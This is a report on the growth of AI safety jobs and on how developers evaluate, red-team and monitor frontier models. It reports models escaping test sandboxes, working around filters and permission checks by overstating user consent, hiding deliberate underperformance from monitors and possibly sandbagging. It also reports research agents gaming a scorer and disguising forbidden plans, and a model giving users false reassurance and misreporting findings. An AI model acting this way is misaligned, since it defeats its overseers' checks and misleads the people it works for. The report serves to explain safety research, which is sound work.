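# AI Safety Jobs in Technology Companies and What Their Growth Shows

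## What an AI safety job is and how such jobs began

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, announced on 1 October 2026 that demand for AI safety staff had risen 91% in a year while overall hiring stayed flat, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Three weeks earlier, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who co-wrote one of the field's founding papers, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

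An AI safety job is one whose main task is to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Employers use the label loosely. The harms range from a chatbot coaching a teenager in self-injury to a plague that AI helped cause. LinkedIn's category, according to Segye Ilbo, includes technical research, policy writing and building safety features into products. The work falls roughly into four kinds, with different histories and probably different causes.

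### Four kinds of work

Catastrophic-risk work deals with harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* advertises such a job on the Preparedness team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team tracks what new models can do, works to keep protections on track for "extreme threats that might arise in the future", and maintains the company's written rules on dangerous abilities. The researcher looks for emerging risks, builds tests to measure them, and plans red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults before others do.

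Alignment researchers try to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. One such job is *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one sample project, staff train a language model to defeat Anthropic's safety techniques and then measure how well it does so. Another topic is scalable oversight, or how people can keep a system honest and helpful once it surpasses them in some field. Much of the work concerns future models more powerful than those now on sale.

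Security staff guard the company and its models against thieves and spies. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who steals it can run it without the owner's filters or monitoring. *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, describes an Anthropic opening for an engineer who can find listening devices and unauthorised radio transmitters in data centres. The engineer would also stop secrets from leaking through electromagnetic signals from electronic equipment.

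Trust and safety, the corporate function that deals with abuse, illegal content and harm to users, is the oldest of the four. Social media companies had large departments for it long before chatbots. Compliance is a related function whose staff check that the company follows the law and its own rules. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) belongs to a department named "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". The analyst reads flagged conversations, decides whether an account has broken the usage policy on hacking and malware, and escalates hard cases, sometimes at weekends. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the LinkedIn figures, includes child safety at Anthropic and child and family policy at Google among its examples of AI safety hiring, though neither has any obvious connection with human extinction.

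Trust and safety work overlaps with work on catastrophic risk, though. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* advertises for an expert to lead attempts to make the company's models produce dangerous biological information. This is catastrophic-risk work, but the job is in a team that deals with online abuse. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for people who would stop misuse of its models. Some concern financial scams, while one is for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms", a trust and safety title for work on a catastrophic risk. A job title alone is therefore poor evidence of which kind of harm a person works on, and the duties in the advertisement are a better guide.

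### What catastrophe means here

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting loss of human control. Extinction risk is the part of it in which humanity dies out. A model could lead to either outcome in two ways. The first is misuse, in which the model gives a person who wants to do great harm the skill to do it. Making a dangerous pathogen takes knowledge of where to start, how to grow the organism and what to do when an experiment fails. Few people have that knowledge, and hardly any of them want to kill. If a model could coach anybody through every step, lack of knowledge would no longer stop the people who do want to. The second is loss of control, which could happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they like, which shapes what it does in training but does not guarantee what it will do elsewhere. The system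 could end up pursuing a goal its makers never intended. If it were also more capable than they are and could act through computers on its own, it would have a reason to stop them from correcting it, because it could not achieve that goal if they switched it off. Misuse would cause extinction only if a disease, or several at once, reached everybody, and loss of control would do so only if the system's projects left people no means to live.

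Neither outcome has happened, so the case for worrying rests on argument and on partial evidence from tests. The argument about misuse is largely that small individual risks add up across many people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios that he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He worried about the chance "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", with casualties that could run to millions. As an invented example, if 100 million people have access to a model that can help with such an attack, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it successfully in a given year, the expected number of attacks is one every ten years. The weak point is the probability per person, which nobody knows and which depends on how much of the difficulty lies in hands-on laboratory work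 that a text-producing model cannot do.

The argument about loss of control depends more on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a point of no return at which companies have models that are smarter than people in every way, do not do what people want, and will not let people switch them off. She thinks that point could come within 12 to 18 months, but grants that there may be more time. Her piece is an appeal to listeners to change jobs, so it presents the urgent case and does not explore the doubts. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, also from 80,000 Hours, lists loss of control among the "core problems" and catastrophic misuse among the "emerging priorities". Companies seem to hire with a different emphasis, since many of the jobs described above concern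 misuse.

### From a few researchers to company policy

Ten years ago almost none of these jobs existed. DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which opened as a nonprofit in December 2015, each assigned a few researchers to safety around 2016. These researchers had little agreed subject matter. People who worried about powerful AI had mostly written philosophy or abstract mathematics, and it was hard to say what practical work an engineer should do.

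"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper of June 2016, described safety problems that researchers could study through experiments on existing systems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google, wrote it with four colleagues, including Paul Christiano and John Schulman of OpenAI. They used the example of a cleaning robot that causes harm by accident. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid doing so (a side effect), or earn its reward for a tidy room by closing its eyes to the mess (reward hacking). Its owner might not have time to check all its work, a problem known as scalable oversight. It might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or learn habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor. The paper argued that such accidents could be taken seriously without invoking extreme scenarios. Its list of problems was in effect the first description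 of AI safety jobs, and it still overlaps with present hiring. Anthropic lists scalable oversight among its topics and cites the paper as earlier work by members of its team.

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, again including Christiano and Amodei, published a method for training a system on human judgements. A person repeatedly watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these preferences and supplies the reward used to train the system. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. This history makes safety work harder to count, because researchers developed the technique partly to keep AI systems doing what people want, and it also made the product saleable. OpenAI now asks applicants for its catastrophic-risk post for experience in areas such as training on human judgements.

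Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI staff left to start a company with safety as its stated purpose. Dario Amodei, who became chief executive, had led AI safety work at OpenAI and been its vice president of research, according to a company profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. From then on, at least three well-funded laboratories employed safety researchers while building the systems that worried those researchers.

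Elsewhere in the industry, staff who worked on present-day harms were losing their jobs. Several large companies had set up AI ethics teams in the late 2010s to study bias, privacy and the effects of products on users. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. That November Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, dismissed nearly all of a group that examined its algorithms for unfairness. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the last members of an ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it was still investing in the field.

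The cuts show how vulnerable such staff are to layoffs, but not that executives singled out ethics, since all three companies were laying off thousands of people in those months. Microsoft let its team go in the same month that its partner, OpenAI, released GPT-4, when one might have expected Microsoft to want more such people. Companies can reverse this kind of hiring within a year or two, and a rise in 2026 starts from a base that these layoffs had lowered, at least for the everyday kinds of work.

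Meanwhile, public debate had turned to whether AI could cause human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading laboratories. The third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign and called such fears premature.

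Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, had raised another objection two months earlier. Responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, she and her colleagues argued that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from harms already under way. Both camps sometimes overstate what the signatures show. The executives were willing to publicly acknowledge the risk, but signing did not commit anyone to spending anything on it, and the sentence they signed contains no probability, date or proposal.

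### How a promise turns into a payroll

Safety frameworks created a kind of obligation to spend money on safety. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company must do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger protection is required. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASL-1, ASL-2 and upward) were modeled on the safety levels used for biological laboratories. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months after setting up a research team called Superalignment. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would write similar rules.

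The trial version of OpenAI's framework graded models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action. A model would cross the threshold for "high" in weapons if, for example, it gave meaningfully better help that let someone with only basic training in a relevant field create a biological, chemical or similar threat. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" in any area after the company added protections.

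Someone then has to find out whether a given model is over the line, which starts with writing a test. *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, an Anthropic advertisement that a professional association reposted, describes a job designing ways to assess what models can do in chemistry and explosives. The person hired also writes threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where someone could stop it. For a chemical weapon, the steps include getting the ingredients, synthesizing the chemical, and turning it into a weapon. The test writer needs to know which step is hardest for an amateur, because a model that helps only with the easy ones adds little to the risk.

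Next, the company needs people to run the tests each time it prepares a model for release. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst*, a job advertisement for a post in safety evaluations, lists the duties as running evaluations before a launch, interpreting the results and pointing out unexpected changes in behaviour. Someone must then judge what the results mean, because "meaningfully better help" has no unit of measurement. If a model answers 70% of a set of expert questions correctly, a person who understands both the chemistry and the test has to say whether the model would meaningfully help an amateur, and someone senior has to accept or reject that judgement.

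The work also has to be repeated, because the first versions of the companies' frameworks called for new tests as effective compute grew. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. OpenAI promised new tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold. A company that releases several models a year under such rules needs separate permanent staff for each dangerous subject, since a chemist cannot judge a hacking test. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, for example, is a post on the Preparedness team for cyber risk alone. Another advertisement for the same team, *Researcher, Preparedness*, says that the company's framework guides the team's work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* describes a job focused on risks from powerful future systems, such as those that would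 count as ASL-3 or ASL-4 under the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Some of this work began before the frameworks. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release in March 2023, when no company had a framework. Those experts were brought in for one model, but a written rule requires the same testing of each later model. Crossing a threshold also creates other kinds of jobs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold for biological and similar weapons, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. These included tighter security around the model file and automatic filters on conversations about such weapons. Both need engineers to build them and analysts to deal with what they catch.

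## What the staff do, from first worry to release decision

Anthropic and OpenAI test whether their leading models can help with biological weapons and publish many of the results in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a model. Two documents show what the staff produce during this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits and goes to vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October, covers a version of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's main model, built for biologists at approved organisations.

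### From a threat model to a score

A subject specialist, such as the chemical weapons policy manager in Anthropic's advertisement, starts by writing a threat model. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the AI model to make and deploy a known weapon. In CB-2, a well-funded team uses it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need. Staff need to test the steps that stop an amateur for CB-1, while for CB-2 they need to find out whether the AI model can replace an expert's judgement, which is much harder to test.

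Evaluation researchers then choose what to measure, usually with biologists from outside the company. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they test related tasks instead. Anthropic prefers long tasks to single questions because a real attempt has many bottlenecks, and a good answer about one does not solve the others. OpenAI's test topics include laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge of biological risk.

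For CB-2, Anthropic works with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on harmless material. In one test, the model has to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a virus's shell will assemble properly. The virus causes no disease, and doctors use its shell in gene therapy. Dyno has not published the sequences, so the answers are very unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

Research engineers run the tests and compare the scores with the company's thresholds for concern. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an early version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would look like a lack of knowledge. The OpenAI figures below come from the addendum, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic's card.

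| Test | Mark for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Anthropic, long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic, virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Anthropic, screening of DNA orders | all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| OpenAI, knowledge of biological risk | 80% | 78.3%, or 85.0% if refusals count as correct |

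OpenAI's mark of 80% lies between the model's two scores, so whether it passes depends on how the staff treat refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored only 63.3%, although the two share the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. OpenAI had changed which questions the model would answer, without adding training data. Counting every refusal as correct gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what someone could get from the model by getting round its training, since it would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. On that basis GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the mark for "high" capability on three of four tests, and OpenAI classified it as high, one level below critical.

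### Compared with whom

A score of 0.58 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would achieve without the model. Staff call the difference the model makes "uplift". The cleanest way to measure it is a trial that compares people working with the model to people who have only the internet. The main human ratings in the Mythos 5.1 card measure it less directly. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through scenarios with the model, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means it offered insight that few experts in the world could supply.

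The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which bears on CB-2, but I would put little weight on the exact numbers because there were so few raters and their ratings varied so widely.

Staff can also compare a model's performance with that of people. Since 2018, Dyno has given 57 people from the top of the American job market in computational biology a puzzle about RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. They receive sequences with measured scores but aren't told what the scores mean. They have to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. People had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computer use and made eight attempts. Anthropic found that the model beat the 75th percentile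 of the human group at design and the 90th at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction.

An exercise that Frontier Design Group ran for Anthropic came closer to the question in CB-2. It paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

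That suggests the model makes up for a good deal of missing expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much it contributed to the result. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without it, though none of them tried to.

### Safeguards, and people who attack them

If a model may have crossed a threshold, machine-learning engineers train classifiers, automatic filters that run alongside it. Policy specialists decide what the classifiers should block, and enforcement analysts follow up on the alarms. For CB-1, Anthropic also rewards outsiders who report weaknesses and has procedures for responding quickly to new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its limits).

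The policy specialists' work is awkward because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that blocks fell by a further 40% or so between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those they replaced. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI checks the customer instead. According to Infobae, an organisation must show a legitimate purpose and have qualified people review the model's output before it informs an experiment.

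Red teamers then try to break the safeguards. Some are employees, like the biosafety specialist OpenAI advertised for, and others work for external evaluators. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes retrying jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models and attacking the new model with automated red teamers.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows clearly what an outside team can do in a short time. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received OpenAI's next flagship model on Monday 26 October and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. It had several versions with different protections switched off, including one without classifiers, which left only the model's trained refusals. Earlier models had refused SecureBio's requests about evading DNA screening even without classifiers, but this one rarely did. When SecureBio reported the problem,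 OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the test.

SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. One layer of protection had largely stopped working, and it took outsiders to get it fixed. But the fault would probably not have exposed ordinary users to dangerous answers, because the versions with full safeguards had refused all along.

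The work continues after release. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude it thought could support weapons development.

### The system card and the recommendation

Policy and research staff bring all this together in the system card. On CB-1, Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes, and treats the model as if it does. On CB-2, it concludes that the model falls short, mostly because of weaknesses that people noticed while working with it. Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It reassured users that obstacles did not matter until someone objected, sometimes misreported what earlier research had found, and gave estimates that turned out to be guesses. Catching many of these errors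 would require knowledge of the field.

So the judgement on CB-2 rests largely on experts' impressions, even though the model passed several of the automated marks. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the same process for Anthropic's November model as "vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He agrees with the company's conclusion on biology, but his complaint seems right to me, because an outsider cannot check whether the company has moved the line if nobody has said in advance what result would cross it.

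The staff who run the tests make recommendations but don't decide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers controls during research, use inside the company, and release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the final decision.

### How a test can mislead

Bad prompts, too little time or missing tools can make a model look less capable in testing than it would be in the hands of a patient attacker. On the RNA puzzle, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it up to 24 hours instead of two, twice the text allowance, and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Anthropic changed all of these at once, so it is unclear which of them helped, but the model could clearly do better than its ordinary score.

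Test conditions can also inflate a model's score. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected a SecureBio score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the models it was compared with had not.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This distorts its score on a test of biological knowledge only if it then gives worse answers than it could. But in a test of whether it obeys its limits, it may behave better than it would elsewhere.

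Anthropic's November results show why safety tests can be hard to interpret. The company put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could not be completed without breaking out of it. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall could therefore come from the models getting better at detecting tests, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much.

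OpenAI's staff monitor the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports that when they told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This is evidence that the model can hide its abilities when told to, not that it does so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next model showed more signs of recognising tests. He also notes that its scores fell slightly on the tests for high biological capability, and worries that it may have been holding back.

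Some tests become less useful for comparing models over time. On the virology questions with images, three recent Claude models scored between 0.55 and 0.59, more than double the experts' average of 0.221, so beating the experts no longer distinguishes one new model from another. The small differences between the models' scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The company also plans to retire the DNA screening test because the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work and fail others that would.

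Replacing old tests is therefore a regular part of the job. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights three new tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). For the first, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The second grades the accuracy and originality of computational methods the model invents. In the third, the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. These tests are closer to research than a quiz is, though a simulation still leaves out hands-on laboratory work.

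### Alignment and interpretability research

Evaluators work to a release date, while alignment researchers mostly work on problems that affect many models. According to Segye Ilbo, OpenAI wants its alignment researchers to design experiments that check whether a model follows human intentions, and to find ways for people to understand and supervise its judgements. Anthropic's researchers also study how to keep a model under control in unfamiliar situations or under attack.

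Some of their work ends up in a system card. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In these cases, the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic still raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because accidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

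Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to an idea, such as deception. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, they have better evidence that the pattern matters than a correlation would give them.

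If researchers can find the pattern inside a model that represents "this is a test", they can suppress it and see whether the model still behaves well. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model behaved badly somewhat more often. The method depends on how well researchers have identified the pattern, and a model may represent the same idea in places they have not found.

Interpretability has practical uses too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to its defences against cyber abuse. These classifiers use the model's internal activity as well as the text.

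In an ordinary week, someone in one of these jobs produces something modest, such as one experiment and its results, a batch of test conversations, or an internal note on why a promising method failed. The work is slow. A researcher proposes a fix, trains a model with it, and checks whether the fix holds in new situations without making the model worse at other tasks. Often the fix fails these checks, and the researcher starts again.

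### A researcher for AI that builds AI

In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher to work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same, with less human supervision each time. The worry is that models could improve faster than anyone can test them. The post was on the Preparedness team and paid between $295,000 and $445,000 a year, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, which credits Business Insider with the story.

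The tasks in the listing are fairly concrete. The researcher would defend models against data poisoning, in which someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data, build tools to interpret models' reasoning, and track how far AI was automating engineering and research inside OpenAI. Yet OpenAI also described the work as thinking about problems that "might exist in the future, but might not exist now", and said it was especially important to be "tasteful and strategic".

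The plainer reading of this phrase is that it refers to the ability to pick problems worth working on, which AI researchers commonly call "taste". Someone who studies dangers that do not yet exist has little else to guide that choice. IBTimes UK relays another suggestion, which is also possible, that the phrase is about tact, since the researcher might have to report alarming findings shortly before the company sells shares to the public.

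In June, OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "high" threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of its framework defined that threshold as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. In November, the company announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released outside the company to reach the threshold.

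Anthropic says its models have not reached its own threshold for automated research, partly because it sees no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI. Thezvi reports that by November METR, an external evaluator, estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model from the one Anthropic was releasing, but the two were close enough in ability that he disputed the company's confidence. Someone in a job like the one OpenAI advertised has to produce and defend such estimates.

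### AI takes over part of the work

Safety staff already use AI on their own tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means dropping a correct answer because the user believes something else. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

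For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. They shared results, so they could build on each other's ideas. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions.

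The score measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a method uses up. With 1 as a perfect result, it is

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. For each fault, the researchers combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes the corresponding root. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall, so an agent could not win by doing very well on only the easy ones. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

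The agents improved the models on all ten faults. For each fault, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents given a human idea as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own.

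Anthropic's researchers do not treat this as a direct contest, and they are right not to. The people submitted one idea each time and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from failed attempts and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and because scores vary by chance, the highest of that many tends to be partly luck. Only four of the seven faults had at least one human idea that both made progress and left the model's general abilities intact. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than these 28.

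An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human participants $150 an hour. The total costs are closer because the agents run for longer. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the training hardware, and one person's eight hours cost at most $1,200. For similar money, the agents make far more attempts.

A smaller trial more closely resembled the work of a frontier developer. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the audit covered only the faults Sonnet 5 had set out to fix, so the two versions may differ more in other respects.

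Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent submitted the same model again, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved its methods. None of the winning methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the tests.

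Under one proposal, people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents would take over much of an alignment researcher's trial and error. They would help much less with a fault that nobody has noticed, because they would have no score to improve. They would also help much less with a fault that appears only after a model has worked alone for days, because each attempt would take too long.

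## Skills, pay and routes into the work

Although AI agents can now do some of this work, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised for safety staff throughout 2026. Their advertisements are a fairly good guide to the skills they want and how flexible they are about formal qualifications.

### What employers ask for

Most research jobs require the ability to program and run experiments on AI models. Anthropic conducts every interview for its alignment science job in Python, the programming language most AI researchers use. It asks applicants for significant engineering experience and some past involvement in AI research, but only "some familiarity" with safety work.

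OpenAI requires no background in safety for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* post, which involves training AI agents to avoid harmful actions. The company welcomes applicants who have only recently decided that safety matters, but they must show that they can take a vague problem with a large model and see it through on their own. For its frontier risk post, by contrast, OpenAI looks for at least two years of experience in AI safety and four in research engineering.

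Google DeepMind's requirements vary in the same way. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires only three years in software or machine learning and some work with research teams, though experience in safety research is an advantage. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) requires applicants to have worked where the most advanced AI is developed and to have experience with the risks of such models, and hardly anyone outside a few companies meets both conditions.

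Security experience matters most for jobs that involve attacking the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* builds demonstrations of how a model could pursue goals at odds with people's, turns them into repeatable tests, and works out why protections fail. OpenAI wants candidates with at least four years of red teaming, security research or similar work, and a record of finding weaknesses in inventive ways.

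For biology posts, the companies want a rarer mix of skills. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) requires strong programming skills, familiarity with the rules on dangerous pathogens, and knowledge of how to measure living systems and alter them, for instance by editing genomes or engineering proteins. OpenAI puts more weight on experience for its biosafety red teaming post, requiring at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That specialist also runs a bounty programme, reviewing the weaknesses that outside researchers submit for a reward. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company must name the exact harm in such job titles to reach the right candidates.

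Statistical skill is especially useful when staff are looking for something very rare. In Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, the company seeks a manager who can draw defensible conclusions from noisy results, and prefers one who has dealt with rare but serious cases. Invented numbers show why. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations. Ten million conversations contain 100 real attempts. The classifier catches 95 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. The share of alarms that are real, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

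95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

The classifier's 95% catch rate is misleading on its own, because only about one in a hundred of the alarms that analysts read would be a real attempt. Raising the threshold for an alarm would save the analysts work and block fewer legitimate biologists, but it would also let more real attempts through. The manager has to choose the threshold and decide when the classifier is ready to use.

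Policy posts need no programming. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) is a Washington job that involves deciding which customers may use the company's most sensitive hacking-related abilities and writing its reports to regulators. Anthropic wants long experience of cybersecurity policy and of dealing with the US government, and prefers candidates who have a security clearance or can get one. The policy lead must still understand classifiers well enough to know what a written rule can achieve.

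Judgement under uncertainty is central to OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role. The threat modeler forecasts dangers, checks that the company's tests cover them, and explains to colleagues why an expensive protection is worth building. OpenAI asks for experience in threat modelling or risk analysis and a good grasp of alignment research. Applicants' judgement is hard to test because it would take several years to see whether their forecasts were right.

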